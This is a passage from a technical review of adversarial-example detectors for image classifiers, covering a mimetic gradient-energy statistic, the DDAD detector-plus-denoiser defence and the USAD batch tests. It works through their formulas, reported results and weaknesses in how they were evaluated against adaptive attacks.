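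Changing the dataset hurt detection far more. A detector trained on CIFAR-10 had an AUC of only 40% to 43% on ImageNet100, which is worse than guessing. When Wang and colleagues trained the network on ImageNet100 images but still took the noise statistics from CIFAR-10, the AUC was at least 98.7%. A defender therefore needs clean training images like those the service will receive, but the source of the noise statistics matters much less.

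Wang and colleagues also ran five attacks on CIFAR-10 that targeted the classifier and the detector together. The detector's AUC fell from above 99% to between 90.2% and 91.8%. They tried only equal weights for the two targets and did not report how many images fooled both networks. Zhou and colleagues later compared the detector with their batch test under an adaptive C&W attack.

### Gradient energy in one formula

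Corbino (2026), in *A Mimetic Detector for Adversarial Image Perturbations*, does without training altogether. A clean photograph is mostly smooth, with abrupt changes at the edges of objects. FGSM and PGD noise changes abruptly from pixel to pixel across the whole image. The detector therefore compares the energy of the image's gradient with the energy of the image itself:

$$T(x)=\frac{(Gu)^{\top}P\,(Gu)}{\sum_{i,j}x_{ij}^2}.$$

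Here $x$ is the grayscale image, and $u$ is the same image padded with one row or column of repeated pixels on each side, written as a vector. The matrix $G$ turns pixel values into estimated rates of change, and the diagonal matrix $P$ holds positive weights for summing their squares. The detector flags the image if $T$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$. As with MDD, the defender sets $\tau$ from clean examples alone.

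"Mimetic" describes $G$, a difference formula that preserves an integral identity linking the gradient and the divergence in ordinary calculus. Corbino chose mimetic operators partly because they are as accurate at the border of the image as in the interior, so the border doesn't raise the statistic. They come in orders $k=2,4,6,8$, and a higher order uses more neighbouring pixels for each estimate.

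In a simplified example, the gradient is the difference between neighbouring pixels in a row of 100, where the first 50 have value 0.2 and the last 50 have value 0.8. The only change is the jump of 0.6 in the middle, so the gradient energy is $0.6^2=0.36$. The squared pixel values add up to 34, so $T=0.36/34\approx 0.011$. Adding noise that alternates between +0.05 and −0.05 makes every neighbouring pair within the two halves differ by 0.1. This raises $T$ to 0.036 or 0.043, depending on whether the noise narrows or widens the jump. Adding a slow wave of the same amplitude instead, with one cosine cycle along the row, leaves $T$ at 0.011.

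Each estimate uses only a few nearby pixels, so the amount of computation grows in proportion to the number of pixels. Most of that computation is one multiplication by a matrix whose entries are almost all zero.

### One picture of peppers

Corbino tested the detector on one photograph, a 227-by-227-pixel picture of peppers, with attacks on SqueezeNet, a small ImageNet classifier. The budget was 16/255, twice the common 8/255. FGSM changed the label from "bell pepper" to "doormat", and 20 steps of PGD changed it to "maraca" with confidence close to 1. The detection margin is the attacked image's value of $T$ divided by the clean image's value:

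| Order of the operator | FGSM margin | PGD margin |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.09 | 1.94 |
| 4 | 4.54 | 2.08 |
| 6 | 4.76 | 2.15 |
| 8 | 5.05 | 2.23 |

A smooth wave with the same maximum height as the attacks left $T$ at 0.99 times its clean value, so the statistic responds to the roughness of an alteration rather than its size.

These are margins, not detection rates, and one photograph isn't enough to estimate a false-alarm rate. A PGD margin of 2 is useful only if clean photographs differ from one another by much less than a factor of 2, which seems unlikely for a mixture of gravel, fur and open sky. $T$ also depends on image size, so a threshold set on large photographs would be wrong for thumbnails. If the row in the example shrinks to 50 pixels, with 25 of each value, the jump is still 0.6 but the squared pixel values add up to only 17, so $T$ doubles without any attack.

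The margins would also be smaller at ordinary budgets, because the noise's energy grows with the square of its amplitude. If the noise kept the same pattern, the order-8 margins would fall to about 2.0 for FGSM and 1.3 for PGD at 8/255, and to about 1.25 and 1.08 at 4/255, the budget Wang and colleagues used for most of their tests.

### When the noise isn't rough

The mimetic detector assumes that adversarial noise has a high spatial frequency, meaning it varies over very short distances. Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021), in *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*, call this a common misconception. They measured how strongly a network's output responds to each frequency in the perturbation. High frequencies mattered most for normally trained CIFAR-10 models, but low and middle frequencies mattered most for ImageNet models. On the larger datasets, attacks restricted to low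 frequencies were still invisible to people. The frequencies also depend on the network, since models trained to resist attacks push the perturbations towards low frequencies, according to *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023).

Yet SqueezeNet is an ImageNet model, and FGSM noise against it raised $T$ fourfold. The sign function in FGSM and PGD may partly explain this. It turns a gently varying gradient into abrupt jumps between $+\epsilon$ and $-\epsilon$, and Maiya and colleagues note that it moves some low-frequency content into high frequencies. $T$ may therefore respond partly to the sign function, which an attacker with a Euclidean budget has no reason to use.

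Results from the detector that Corbino considers closest to his own support the same conclusion. For each attack, Harder, Pfreundt and colleagues (2021), in *SpectralDefense*, trained a logistic regression on the strength of every frequency in the image. On CIFAR-10, the AUC was 99.7% against FGSM and 97.9% against PGD at a budget of 0.03, roughly 8/255. Against the two attacks that minimise the alteration, DeepFool and C&W, it was 60.9% and 56.1%, hardly better than guessing. Apart from effects at the border, $T$ is a weighted average over the same frequencies, so it is unlikely to detect attacks that a detector trained on all of them missed.

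Corbino concedes that an attacker who minimises $T$ while still fooling the classifier can bring it close to its clean value, though the attack would then succeed less often or need a larger budget. He calls the gap between FGSM and PGD "a mild preview" of this, since PGD fooled the classifier more thoroughly and raised $T$ less. He did not run such an attack, but it would be easy to set up because $T$ has a simple formula and gradient, and the attacker needs no copy of a trained detector.

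### What the defender must know in advance

Perturbation Forgery requires clean training images from the right source, a classifier on which to run FGSM, a rough idea of the attacker's budget, and a guess about where in the image the noise will be. The mimetic detector requires only enough clean images to set a threshold, but it assumes that clean images are smooth and attacks are rough. It has no other description of an attack, so it can't be retrained when that assumption fails.

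The two detectors could easily disagree about the same image. Diff-PGD puts much of its noise in detailed areas, where a clean photograph already has most of its gradient energy, so $T$ would probably change little. Perturbation Forgery is prepared for this case by its edge mask. Both detectors classify each image quickly, but their speed doesn't mean that roughness or learned noise texture is the right quantity to measure.

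Another candidate, *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP* (Krakover, Levi and colleagues, 2026), uses the similarity between an image and written prompts in CLIP, without adversarial examples or access to the classifier. They report that small alterations shift CLIP's features consistently. Harder and colleagues failed to detect DeepFool and C&W from the pixels, then applied the same frequency analysis to the feature maps inside the attacked network. That version detected all five of their attacks well, but it needs access to the classifier, which both fast detectors were designed to avoid.

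## DDAD: a batch test that sends flagged inputs to a denoiser

A batch test that discards every window it flags loses clean images even when it correctly detects an attack. If five images in a window of 50 are adversarial, the service loses the other 45 as well. DDAD (distributional-discrepancy-based adversarial defence) instead sends flagged windows to a denoiser, so every image still gets a label. Zhang and colleagues argue that this matters most where data are scarce, as with medical images of rare diseases.

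A service could also avoid discarding images by cleaning all of them, as DiffPure does. Zhang (2025), in *Leveraging Distributional Discrepancies For Accuracy-robustness Trade-off*, points out that this approach needs a pre-trained diffusion model, is slow, and adds noise to clean images, which lowers accuracy on them. DDAD's detector is meant to let clean images skip this step. An older defence, MagNet, also combined a detector with a cleaning network, but it discarded the images it flagged and cleaned the rest.

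*One Stone, Two Birds* (Zhang, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2025), the version published at the machine-learning conference ICML, shortens the name to DAD. The "stone" in the title is MMD-OPT, a version of MMD that is used first to train the denoiser and then to decide which batches need it.

### Training the detector and the denoiser

DDAD leaves the service's classifier unchanged and trains two other components in sequence. The first, MMD-OPT, has the same form as SAMMD's statistic, with a kernel that compares semantic features. Zhang and colleagues tune the kernel for test power on clean and adversarial images, which usually takes less than a minute on CIFAR-10.

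With MMD-OPT fixed, they train the denoiser, an image-to-image network called DUNET, by repeating four steps:

1. Take a batch of clean images $C$ with correct labels $c$, and attack it to get an adversarial batch $A$.
2. Add Gaussian noise $\eta$ with standard deviation 0.25 to every pixel value.
3. Pass the noisy batch through the denoiser $g$, and then through the classifier $f$.
4. Adjust the denoiser to reduce

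$$\text{MMD-OPT}\big(C,\;g(A+\eta)\big)\;+\;\alpha\,\ell\big(f(g(A+\eta)),\,c\big),\qquad \alpha=0.01 .$$

The first term is small when the denoised batch, taken as a group, resembles the clean batch, but this doesn't ensure that the labels are right. If half the images are cats and half are dogs, the denoiser could turn every cat into a dog and every dog into a cat. The two batches would still match as groups, but every label would be wrong. The classification loss $\ell$ in the second term prevents this by penalizing denoised images that aren't classified with their original labels.

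On a pixel scale of 0 to 1, the added noise has a standard deviation of about 64/255, eight times the usual perturbation budget of 8/255. Zhang and colleagues took the idea from denoised smoothing, a defence that can prove that no small alteration changes an image's label. The proof depends on a vote over many noisy copies of the image. DDAD takes no such vote, so the proof doesn't apply to it, but training with the noise raised accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 images from 65.31% to 67.53% at a budget of 8/255, and from 81.04% to 84.38% under an attack with a Euclidean budget of 0.5.

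Both components need adversarial examples for training. Zhang and colleagues made them with the minimum-margin attack (MMA) and tested DDAD on other attacks, which they call unseen. Those attacks are not entirely unseen, because they include AutoAttack, and MMA was designed as a faster alternative to it. The main tests also used the same budgets as training. The results on the Euclidean attacks are better evidence that the defence generalises.

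### Routing a batch

Once deployed, DDAD compares each incoming batch with a batch of clean images held out from training. If MMD-OPT is below a threshold $t$, the batch goes directly to the classifier. Otherwise, the whole batch goes through the denoiser before the classifier. The only harm from a false alarm is therefore some loss of accuracy on clean images.

DDAD uses a fixed threshold instead of setting one by shuffling images. Zhang and colleagues chose the values, 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and 0.02 for ImageNet, from results on validation data. They say they set the maximum false-alarm rate at 5%, but a fixed threshold doesn't guarantee this rate the way a permutation test does. They report the accuracy of the complete defence, but not the test's power or its measured false-alarm rate.

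### A bound on the damage

A theorem motivates both uses of MMD-OPT. Let $P$ be the distribution of clean images and $Q$ the distribution of adversarial ones, and let $R_P$ and $R_Q$ be the classifier's error rates on them. Define the $L^1$ distance as

$$d_1(P,Q)=2\sup_B\big|P(B)-Q(B)\big|,$$

where $B$ ranges over all sets of images to which both distributions assign a probability. The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 2 for distributions that don't overlap. Theorem 1 states that

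$$R_Q\;\le\;R_P+d_1(P,Q).$$

The proof assumes that a permitted alteration never changes an image's true label, so one correct labelling applies to both distributions. The difference between the error rates is then

$$R_Q-R_P=\int \big(q(x)-p(x)\big)\,e(x)\,dx\;\le\;\int|q(x)-p(x)|\,dx=d_1(P,Q),$$

where $p$ and $q$ are the densities and $e(x)$ is 1 if the classifier mislabels $x$ and 0 if it doesn't. Comparable bounds for classifiers moved to a new kind of data carry an extra constant, because the correct labelling may change along with the data.

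Zhang and colleagues infer that an attacker who wants to evade a detector of distributional differences must bring $Q$ closer to $P$, which by the theorem limits the damage. This is also a reason to train the denoiser to bring its output closer to $P$.

The bound is true but barely limits the error rate under most attacks. An error rate can't exceed 1, so the bound is uninformative once the distance reaches 1, or slightly earlier if the classifier already makes mistakes on clean data. Successful attacks are close to that point or beyond it. The attack that lowered a wide network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 96.2% to 2.6% raised its error rate by 0.936, so by the theorem the distance was at least 0.936.

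The proof's bound on the increase in error is also twice as large as it needs to be. If $B$ is the set of images that the classifier mislabels, then $R_Q-R_P=Q(B)-P(B)$, which is at most half of $d_1(P,Q)$. With this correction, the distance in the CIFAR-10 example must have been at least 1.87 out of a possible 2, so the clean and attacked distributions barely overlapped. The sharper bound is informative at distances between 1 and 2, but it guarantees a low error rate only if the attacker or the denoiser makes the distributions nearly identical.

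Zhang and colleagues state the theorem for two classes, but this restriction is minor because the argument uses only the fact that each answer is right or wrong. A more serious problem is that the theorem concerns $d_1$ while the detector measures MMD. They switched because nobody has an unbiased estimate of $d_1$ from a finite sample, but a small MMD doesn't imply a small $d_1$. For example, suppose every clean photograph had only even pixel values and an attacker added 1 to each. The two distributions would have no images in common, so $d_1$ would be 2, yet a Gaussian kernel on the pixels would give a tiny MMD. Lowering MMD-OPT therefore doesn't necessarily limit the damage an attacker can do.

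### Accuracy under attack

Zhang and colleagues tested the defence on the full CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test sets in batches of 100. They used a WideResNet-28-10 and a perturbation budget of 8/255 for CIFAR-10, and a ResNet-50 and a budget of 4/255 for ImageNet. They compared the defence with the strongest adversarially trained network for each dataset and with two defences that clean every image with a diffusion model.

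| Defence | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, attacked | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDAD | 94.16% | 67.53% | 78.61% | 53.85% |
| Adversarial training | 87.51% | 63.38% | 64.02% | 34.96% |
| DiffPure | 90.07% | 46.84% | 71.48% | 38.71% |
| Lee and Kim's purifier | 90.16% | 55.82% | 70.74% | 42.15% |

DDAD leads in all four columns, and by almost twelve points on attacked ImageNet images. With a larger classifier on CIFAR-10, its lead over the best adversarially trained network was smaller, at 67.68% against 66.56%. Under a Euclidean budget of 0.5 with the smaller classifier, DDAD reached 84.38% and Lee and Kim's purifier reached 83.59%. That gap is about as large as DDAD's standard deviation over five runs.

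DDAD and the purifiers were tested against PGD with EOT, using 200 steps on CIFAR-10 and 20 on ImageNet. Each step averaged the gradient over 20 draws of the noise. The adversarially trained networks were tested against AutoAttack instead, because they had been trained on PGD examples. AutoAttack was weaker than PGD with EOT against DDAD, which kept 72.21% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10.

In another test, the attacker computed gradients as if the cleaning step left the image unchanged. DDAD's accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 images was 87.13%, compared with 88.40% for Lee and Kim's purifier, but DDAD was four percentage points more accurate on clean images.

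DDAD also did well against examples aimed at other classifiers. Its accuracy on PGD examples made with four other networks was between 80.3% and 81.5%, and raising the perturbation budget from 8/255 to 12/255 hardly changed it. The denoiser alone lowers accuracy on clean images to 85.07%, so it, rather than the attack, probably caused most of the loss in this test.

Each batch in the table was either entirely adversarial or entirely clean, which is the easiest case for a batch test. The baselines label each image separately, so they don't benefit from unmixed batches.

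### How adaptive was the attack?

Zhang and colleagues describe their PGD attack as adaptive because it covers the whole defence. At each step, it calculates MMD-OPT for the current batch. If the value is below the threshold, the attack follows the gradient through the classifier alone. Otherwise, it follows the gradient through both the denoiser and the classifier. This would be a reasonable design, but their algorithm appears to have two flaws.

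First, the algorithm moves the images in the direction that *increases* MMD-OPT plus 0.01 times the classification loss. An attacker who wanted to pass the detector would subtract MMD-OPT from the objective, as the dilemma in the paper's own theoretical argument requires. If the experiments followed this algorithm, the attack made its batches easier to detect, and we can't learn from the results how well DDAD would work against an attacker who tried to evade it.

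Second, the attack sets its threshold at 0.05, while the defence uses 0.5 on CIFAR-10 and 0.02 on ImageNet. When MMD-OPT falls between the two values, the attack prepares its images for the wrong route. The threshold experiment on ImageNet suggests that this happened:

| Defence's threshold on ImageNet | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.010 or 0.015 | 76.61% | 53.75% |
| 0.020 or 0.025 | 78.61% | 53.75% |
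| 0.030, 0.040 or 0.050 | 78.61% | 0.46% |

Moving the threshold from 0.025 to 0.030 removed almost all the protection, so nearly every attacked batch must have scored above 0.025 in the first case and below 0.030 in the second. Such scores are below the attack's own threshold of 0.05, so the attack would have targeted only the classifier, while the defence sent the batches to the denoiser. In that case, the 53.85% in the main results measures how well the denoiser repairs images that were not designed to withstand it. An attack that accounted for the denoiser would probably do more damage.

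The table also shows a narrow margin between the scores of clean and attacked batches. Raising the threshold from 0.015 to 0.020 improved clean accuracy, so some clean batches must have scored above 0.015, while the attacked batches scored less than 0.030. An attacker who reduced the statistic by about a third would get below the chosen threshold of 0.020 and reach the undefended classifier, which was right 0.46% of the time.

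An attacker could do more harm with a small perturbation that passes the detector than with a larger one that gets flagged. Zhang and colleagues point out that adversarial images become indistinguishable from clean ones as the perturbation budget approaches zero, and they use this to justify a lower threshold on ImageNet. But an attacker may choose to use only part of the budget. Roth and colleagues lowered another ImageNet classifier's accuracy to 7.2% with a budget of 2/255, and Zhang and colleagues tested ImageNet only at 4/255.

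The same experiment is evidence against relying on the theorem for this detector. The classifier's error rate rose from 21.39% on clean images to 99.54% under attack, an increase that requires an $L^1$ distance of at least 0.78. But MMD-OPT stayed below 0.03 on a scale that Zhang summarises as 0 for identical distributions and 1 for different ones.

On CIFAR-10, accuracy at the 8/255 budget was 66.98% for every threshold from 0.05 to 0.70 and fell only to 64.75% at 1.00. Most attacked batches therefore scored far above the attack's threshold, so the attack was optimized through the denoiser. This makes the 67.53% in the main results more credible than the ImageNet figure, although the objective still rewarded a higher MMD-OPT.

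Under the Euclidean attack, accuracy was 73.40% for thresholds up to 0.10 and 84.38% from 0.50 upwards. Oddly, the defence improved when it sent fewer batches to the denoiser, and the reason is unclear. The attack's images may have been designed for the denoiser and done less harm when they reached the classifier directly. In that case, an attacker who knew the real threshold would have aimed at the classifier. But this doesn't explain why the denoiser on its own had an accuracy of 85.01% under the same attack.

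### What the detector adds

Zhang and colleagues also tested the denoiser without the detector, applying it to every CIFAR-10 batch. Clean accuracy was 85.07%, compared with 94.16% for the full defence, and accuracy under attack at 8/255 was 71.76%, compared with 67.53%. Adding the detector therefore raises clean accuracy by nine points and lowers accuracy under attack by about four. If the four-point loss came entirely from batches the detector missed, and the classifier mislabelled every image in them, the detector would have missed about 6% of the attacked batches. The attacks in the two tests may also have differed in strength.

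Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often attacks occur. If the invented labelling service used batches of 100 and an attacker filled a tenth of the batches, overall accuracy would be 91.5% with the detector and 83.7% without it. The detector raises overall accuracy if fewer than about 68% of batches are adversarial. An operator might still prefer to denoise everything if they care mainly about the attacked images, because each mistake could open a door or approve a payment.

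#### Mixed batches

The detector can't route the images in a batch separately, so a mixed batch gets the wrong treatment for some of them. Zhang and colleagues varied the share of adversarial images per batch on CIFAR-10 and measured accuracy over all the images:

| Adversarial share of each batch | DDAD | Lee and Kim's purifier | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 91.22% | 86.73% | 85.10% |
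| 20% | 87.15% | 83.29% | 82.68% |
| 30% | 81.77% | 79.86% | 80.27% |
| 50% | 77.78% | 72.99% | 75.45% |
| 100% | 67.53% | 55.82% | 63.38% |

They explain that the detector usually lets a batch through when its share of adversarial examples is low and flags it when the share is higher. The figures from 30% upwards fit this explanation well. Accuracy falls slowly in that range because the denoiser handles nearly every input.

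The 10% figure is more surprising. If those batches skipped the denoiser and the classifier labelled 94.16% of the clean images correctly, it must also have labelled roughly 65% of the adversarial images correctly. A successful attack on this classifier would leave its accuracy on adversarial images close to zero, so these images probably weren't designed for the classifier alone. An attacker who knew that a diluted batch would pass the detector could target the undefended classifier and perhaps fool it every time.

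Overall accuracy would hardly reveal such an attack. Even if the classifier mislabelled every adversarial image, it would still label about 84.7% of the whole mixture correctly. That is a percentage point higher than its accuracy if every image were denoised, even though denoising would let it label about seven in ten of the attacked images correctly.

#### A robust classifier behind the detector

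Placing an adversarially trained classifier behind DDAD might make missed batches less harmful. Zhang and colleagues tested this with four kinds of adversarial training. On fully adversarial batches, adding DDAD raised these classifiers' accuracy by 1.1 to 1.6 points with batches of 25, and by 3.3 to 4.8 points with the largest batches tested. The best combination reached 52.18% accuracy, compared with 67.53% for DDAD with an ordinary classifier, and it was also much less accurate than that setup on mostly clean batches. Zhang and colleagues did not test the combination against an attacker who tried to evade the detector, the case in which a robust classifier would be most useful.

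### Small batches and running time

DDAD needs fairly large batches. Zhang and colleagues measured its clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 for batch sizes from 10 to 110 and found that it became stable only at about 100, so they used that size in their main tests. The fixed threshold may be partly responsible. For clean data, random variation in the estimated squared MMD is roughly proportional to one over the batch size, so it is about ten times larger with 10 images than with 100. A permutation test would raise its threshold to compensate, but a fixed threshold flags more clean batches as they get smaller. These false alarms do limited damage because they only send clean images through the denoiser, and about 85% of those images are still labelled correctly afterwards.

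For services that receive images one at a time, Zhang and colleagues suggest queuing them until there are enough to test, for example 50. They consider the resulting wait acceptable when traffic is heavy, and suggest using smaller batches when it is light. Smaller batches shorten the wait but make the test less reliable, and an attacker can choose to send images at quiet times. Even a queue of 50 is only half the size at which accuracy became stable. They say the expected perturbation score might work with fewer images but takes a long time to compute.

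DDAD needs little computation per image. One A100 graphics card processed the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images in 32 seconds, and two processed 50,000 ImageNet images in three minutes and eight seconds. In tests by Sun and colleagues, DiffPure took 3.9 seconds for a single CIFAR-10 image on an A100, about 1,200 times as long as DDAD. Training the detector and denoiser took 56 minutes on two cards for CIFAR-10 and just under ten hours on four for ImageNet. To shorten ImageNet training, Zhang and colleagues used only 100 images from each of the thousand classes.

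Waiting is not a problem when nobody needs an immediate answer. Zhang and colleagues propose using DDAD to clean a dataset before fine-tuning a pre-trained model on it, for example when a client has a small collection of images for a specialised task and some may be adversarial. The client can use batches of any size and keep every image. But Zhang and colleagues did not test this use, and the drop from 94.16% to 85.07% on clean images suggests that the denoiser removes some useful detail. A client with few images would have to check whether fine-tuning on the cleaned batches produces a better model than leaving them out.

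## USAD: batch tests of feature spread and response to noise

DDAD needed batches of about 100 images before its accuracy settled. SAMMD, Gao and colleagues' MMD test on semantic features, also weakens in small batches. Zhou and colleagues ran a test of this kind on fully adversarial batches, and it flagged about 91% of batches of 100 images, 78% of batches of 50 and 59% of batches of 20. They think the statistic itself is the problem, since careful tuning of the kernel and threshold had not fixed the weakness. Their detector, USAD (uncertainty-aware statistical adversarial detection), keeps the semantic features and the permutation test but replaces MMD with two other statistics.

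### What MMD misses in a small batch

MMD compares the average positions of two groups in the space that the kernel defines. Zhou and colleagues argue that attacks also change how widely a group's features spread and how much each image's features move under noise. In their plots, adversarial batches had a clearly larger spread than clean ones, but the MMD values of the two largely overlapped.

With a characteristic kernel and enough data, MMD would also detect a change in spread. According to *Kernel Two-Sample Tests in High Dimension* (2022), the differences in moments (means, variances and so on) that a kernel test can detect depend on the number of dimensions and the sample size together. The diagnosis that MMD misses changes in spread therefore applies to small samples in many dimensions.

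*Generalized Kernel Two-Sample Tests* (Song and Chen, 2020) shows that the MMD test can miss a difference in variance. In each run, the test compared two samples of 50 points drawn from normal distributions in 50 dimensions. It rejected the hypothesis that the distributions were the same in 91.2% of 1,000 runs when their means differed, but in only 7.1% when the means were equal and one distribution had 10% more variance. That is barely more than the 5% expected from false alarms.

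The estimated squared MMD is $s_X+s_Y-2s_{XY}$, where $s_X$ and $s_Y$ are the average similarities within the two groups and $s_{XY}$ is the average similarity across them. If the second group is more spread out, $s_Y$ falls below $s_{XY}$ and $s_X$ rises above it. In Song and Chen's simulation, both deviations were larger than in the run with different means, but they had opposite signs and almost cancelled.

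An example with four points shows this. Let the clean inputs be −0.5 and 0.5 and the queries −1 and 1, with the kernel $\exp(-(a-b)^2/2)$ as before. The similarity is 0.607 within the clean pair and 0.135 within the query pair, and the average across the pairs is 0.604. The estimated squared MMD is $0.607+0.135-1.207=-0.465$, which does not indicate a difference, although the two within-pair similarities are far apart.

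### Variance discrepancy

The first statistic in USAD compares those two within-group values directly. With $\phi(y)$ for the semantic features of a query and $k$ for a kernel on them, the estimated spread of $m$ queries is

$$\hat V(Y)=\frac1m\sum_{j}k\big(\phi(y_j),\phi(y_j)\big)-\frac{1}{m(m-1)}\sum_{i\ne j}k\big(\phi(y_i),\phi(y_j)\big).$$

Zhou and colleagues use a Gaussian kernel, for which the first term is 1, so the spread is one minus the average similarity between different queries. The variance discrepancy (VD) is the squared gap between the reference set and the window:

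$$\widehat{\mathrm{VD}}=\big(\hat V(X)-\hat V(Y)\big)^2 .$$

In the four-point example, the spreads are 0.393 and 0.865, so VD is about 0.22. For the pairs (0, 1) and (2, 3) from the earlier example, VD is zero, while the squared MMD was 0.769. VD doesn't change when a group moves without spreading, so it can't be used as a general test of whether two distributions differ.

Before USAD, Song and Chen split their test statistic into a part equivalent to MMD and a part for the differences that MMD tends to miss. With a Gaussian kernel and groups of equal size, the second part equals VD up to a scaling factor. Zhou and colleagues' contribution is applying it to the semantic features of adversarial images. They also tried maximum variance discrepancy, an existing statistic that compares the spread in every direction instead of the total spread. VD did better against all four attacks, probably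 because a single total is easier to estimate from 50 images. Against FGSM, for example, VD had 95.7% power, compared with 52.2% for maximum variance discrepancy.

### Perturbation-based covariance discrepancy

The second statistic measures response to noise. For each image, in the window and in the reference set, the test

1. makes $K=200$ noisy copies by adding Gaussian noise $\delta_k$ with a standard deviation of 1/255;
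2. passes each copy through the classifier and takes its semantic features, which it reduces to fewer dimensions;
3. computes the covariance matrix of those features,

$$\Sigma_x=\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(\phi(x+\delta_k)-\bar\phi_x\big)\big(\phi(x+\delta_k)-\bar\phi_x\big)^{\top},$$

where $\bar\phi_x$ is the average over the copies. Large entries on the diagonal mean that the features move a lot under noise, and the other entries record which features move together. The perturbation-based covariance discrepancy (PCD) is then the squared MMD between the two sets of matrices, with a kernel $\rho$ that compares matrices:

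$$\widehat{\mathrm{PCD}}=\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\ne j}\rho(\Sigma_{x_i},\Sigma_{x_j})+\frac{1}{m(m-1)}\sum_{i\ne j}\rho(\Sigma_{y_i},\Sigma_{y_j})-\frac{2}{nm}\sum_{i,j}\rho(\Sigma_{x_i},\Sigma_{y_j}).$$

This puts a perturbation metric inside a batch test. The random-perturbation detector of Huang and colleagues also adds noise to each image many times, but it needs adversarial examples to learn which responses are suspicious. PCD only checks whether the responses in the window follow the same distribution as those in the reference set, so it doesn't matter whether adversarial examples respond more strongly or more weakly. This helps because Malik and colleagues found that the direction of the difference depends on the strength of the noise. But PCD is an MMD, so it has the same need for data.

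Zhou and colleagues used a two-dimensional toy problem to check that each statistic measures what they intended. Widening the group of queries raised VD and left PCD at zero. Moving the queries towards the decision boundary raised PCD from 0 to 1.64 and left VD close to zero. On CIFAR-10 attacks at a budget of 1/255, VD's detection rate was highest for the attacks that changed the spread most, ranging from 26.1% for AutoAttack to 79.4% for FGSM.

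The evidence that adversarial examples lie closer to the decision boundary than clean images is weaker. The USAD paper reports distances only for adversarial examples, so its figures don't show this difference. Roth and colleagues had found that PGD examples lie farther from the boundary than clean images.

### One number and a threshold

USAD puts the two statistics in a vector $T=(\widehat{\mathrm{VD}},\widehat{\mathrm{PCD}})^{\top}$ and computes

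$$T^{\top}\,\hat\Sigma^{-1}\,T .$$

The matrix $\hat\Sigma$ contains the variances and covariance of the two statistics on clean data. The defender estimates it by repeatedly drawing two separate groups from a pool of clean images and computing both statistics each time. If the statistics are uncorrelated, the formula divides each by its standard deviation, squares the results and adds them. Any correlation makes it also discount the variation they share.

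The test sets its threshold from 100 random shuffles of the window and the reference set, keeping $\hat\Sigma$ fixed. At the 5% level, it flags the window if at most four of the 100 shuffled values are at least as large as the real one.

$\hat\Sigma$ depends only on clean images, so the weights are the same for every attack and don't adapt to the queries. Zhou and colleagues nevertheless describe the weighting as adaptive, with each statistic weighted by how informative it is about the queries.

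### Ten queries instead of a hundred

The main experiment uses CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 classifier, and PGD with a budget of 4/255 and five steps. Every query is an adversarial example that fooled the classifier. MMD-DUAL is the best of three tests in the comparison that combine several kernels. The figures are power at a 5% false-alarm rate:

| Test | 10 queries | 20 queries | 30 queries | 50 queries |
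|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAMMD | 29.2% | 48.6% | 65.0% | 83.2% |
| MMD-DUAL | 75.2% | 97.8% | 100% | 100% |
| PCD alone | 48.6% | 82.8% | 95.8% | 100% |
| VD alone | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| USAD | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The gap between USAD and SAMMD is very large. USAD's gap with MMD-DUAL is less certain, because Zhou and colleagues limited the multi-kernel tests to two kernels each to match USAD's two statistics. VD alone reaches 100%, so this experiment gives no reason to combine it with anything else.

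An operator who doesn't know which statistic suits the classifier has good reason to use both, because VD is less dependable on other classifiers. With 50 queries, VD had 51.6% power against FGSM at 4/255 on ImageNet, while PCD had 93.1% and USAD 96.6%. Against PGD on a wide residual network for CIFAR-10, VD had 32.1%, PCD 93.7% and USAD 95.9%. On a vision transformer (a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches), VD's power against FGSM was 81.1% at 3/255 but 64.3% at 8/255, so a stronger attack isn't always easier for VD to detect. PCD had 100% power on the same network at every budget.

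Very small alterations remain hard to detect. For PGD at 1/255 and 50 queries, USAD's power was 66.3% on CIFAR-10 and 21.7% on ImageNet, compared with 19.2% and 9.0% for SAMMD.

The test also works on examples aimed at a different network. When the attacker made AutoAttack examples on a wide residual network and the defender took features from a ResNet-18, SAMMD's power dropped from 99.5% to 38.7%, while USAD stayed at 100%. VD and USAD kept nearly full power against sparse attacks that alter 10 to 100 pixels. In a small video trial, the method detected 81.5% of 65 attacked clips with no false alarms, but the permutation test's guarantee doesn't extend to that trial because neighbouring frames resemble each other.

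The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain because the paper reports different results for nominally the same setting. SAMMD's power against PGD at 4/255 with 50 queries is 83.2% in one experiment and 56.2% in another. PCD's power at 3/255 is 92.4% in one experiment and 31.3% in another that used 100 reference images. The ranking of USAD above SAMMD is better supported than any single percentage, because USAD has higher power in every comparison of the two except where both reach 100%.

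### When most of the window is clean

Zhou and colleagues then mixed clean images into windows of 50, again with PGD at 4/255. The last column contains no adversarial examples, so it shows false alarms:

| Test | 0% clean | 40% clean | 60% clean | 80% clean | 100% clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAMMD | 82.8% | 34.4% | 19.6% | 5.2% | 4.0% |
| PCD alone | 99.6% | 35.6% | 14.2% | 6.6% | 5.6% |
| VD alone | 100% | 100% | 99.8% | 77.8% | 6.0% |
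| USAD | 100% | 100% | 90.0% | 35.0% | 3.8% |

VD resists dilution well, and a formula in their appendix helps explain why. Let $a$ be the adversarial share of the window, $V_A$ and $V_P$ the spreads of adversarial and clean features, and $\mathrm{MMD}^2$ the squared distance between the two kinds. The spread of the mixture then exceeds the clean spread by

$$a\big[(V_A-V_P)+(1-a)\,\mathrm{MMD}^2\big].$$

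The second term arises because a mixture of two groups with different centres has a wider spread than the groups have on average. A shift in average features therefore helps VD detect a mixed window, although VD can't detect that shift in a fully adversarial window. But if the adversarial features are more tightly clustered than the clean ones, the two terms partly cancel.

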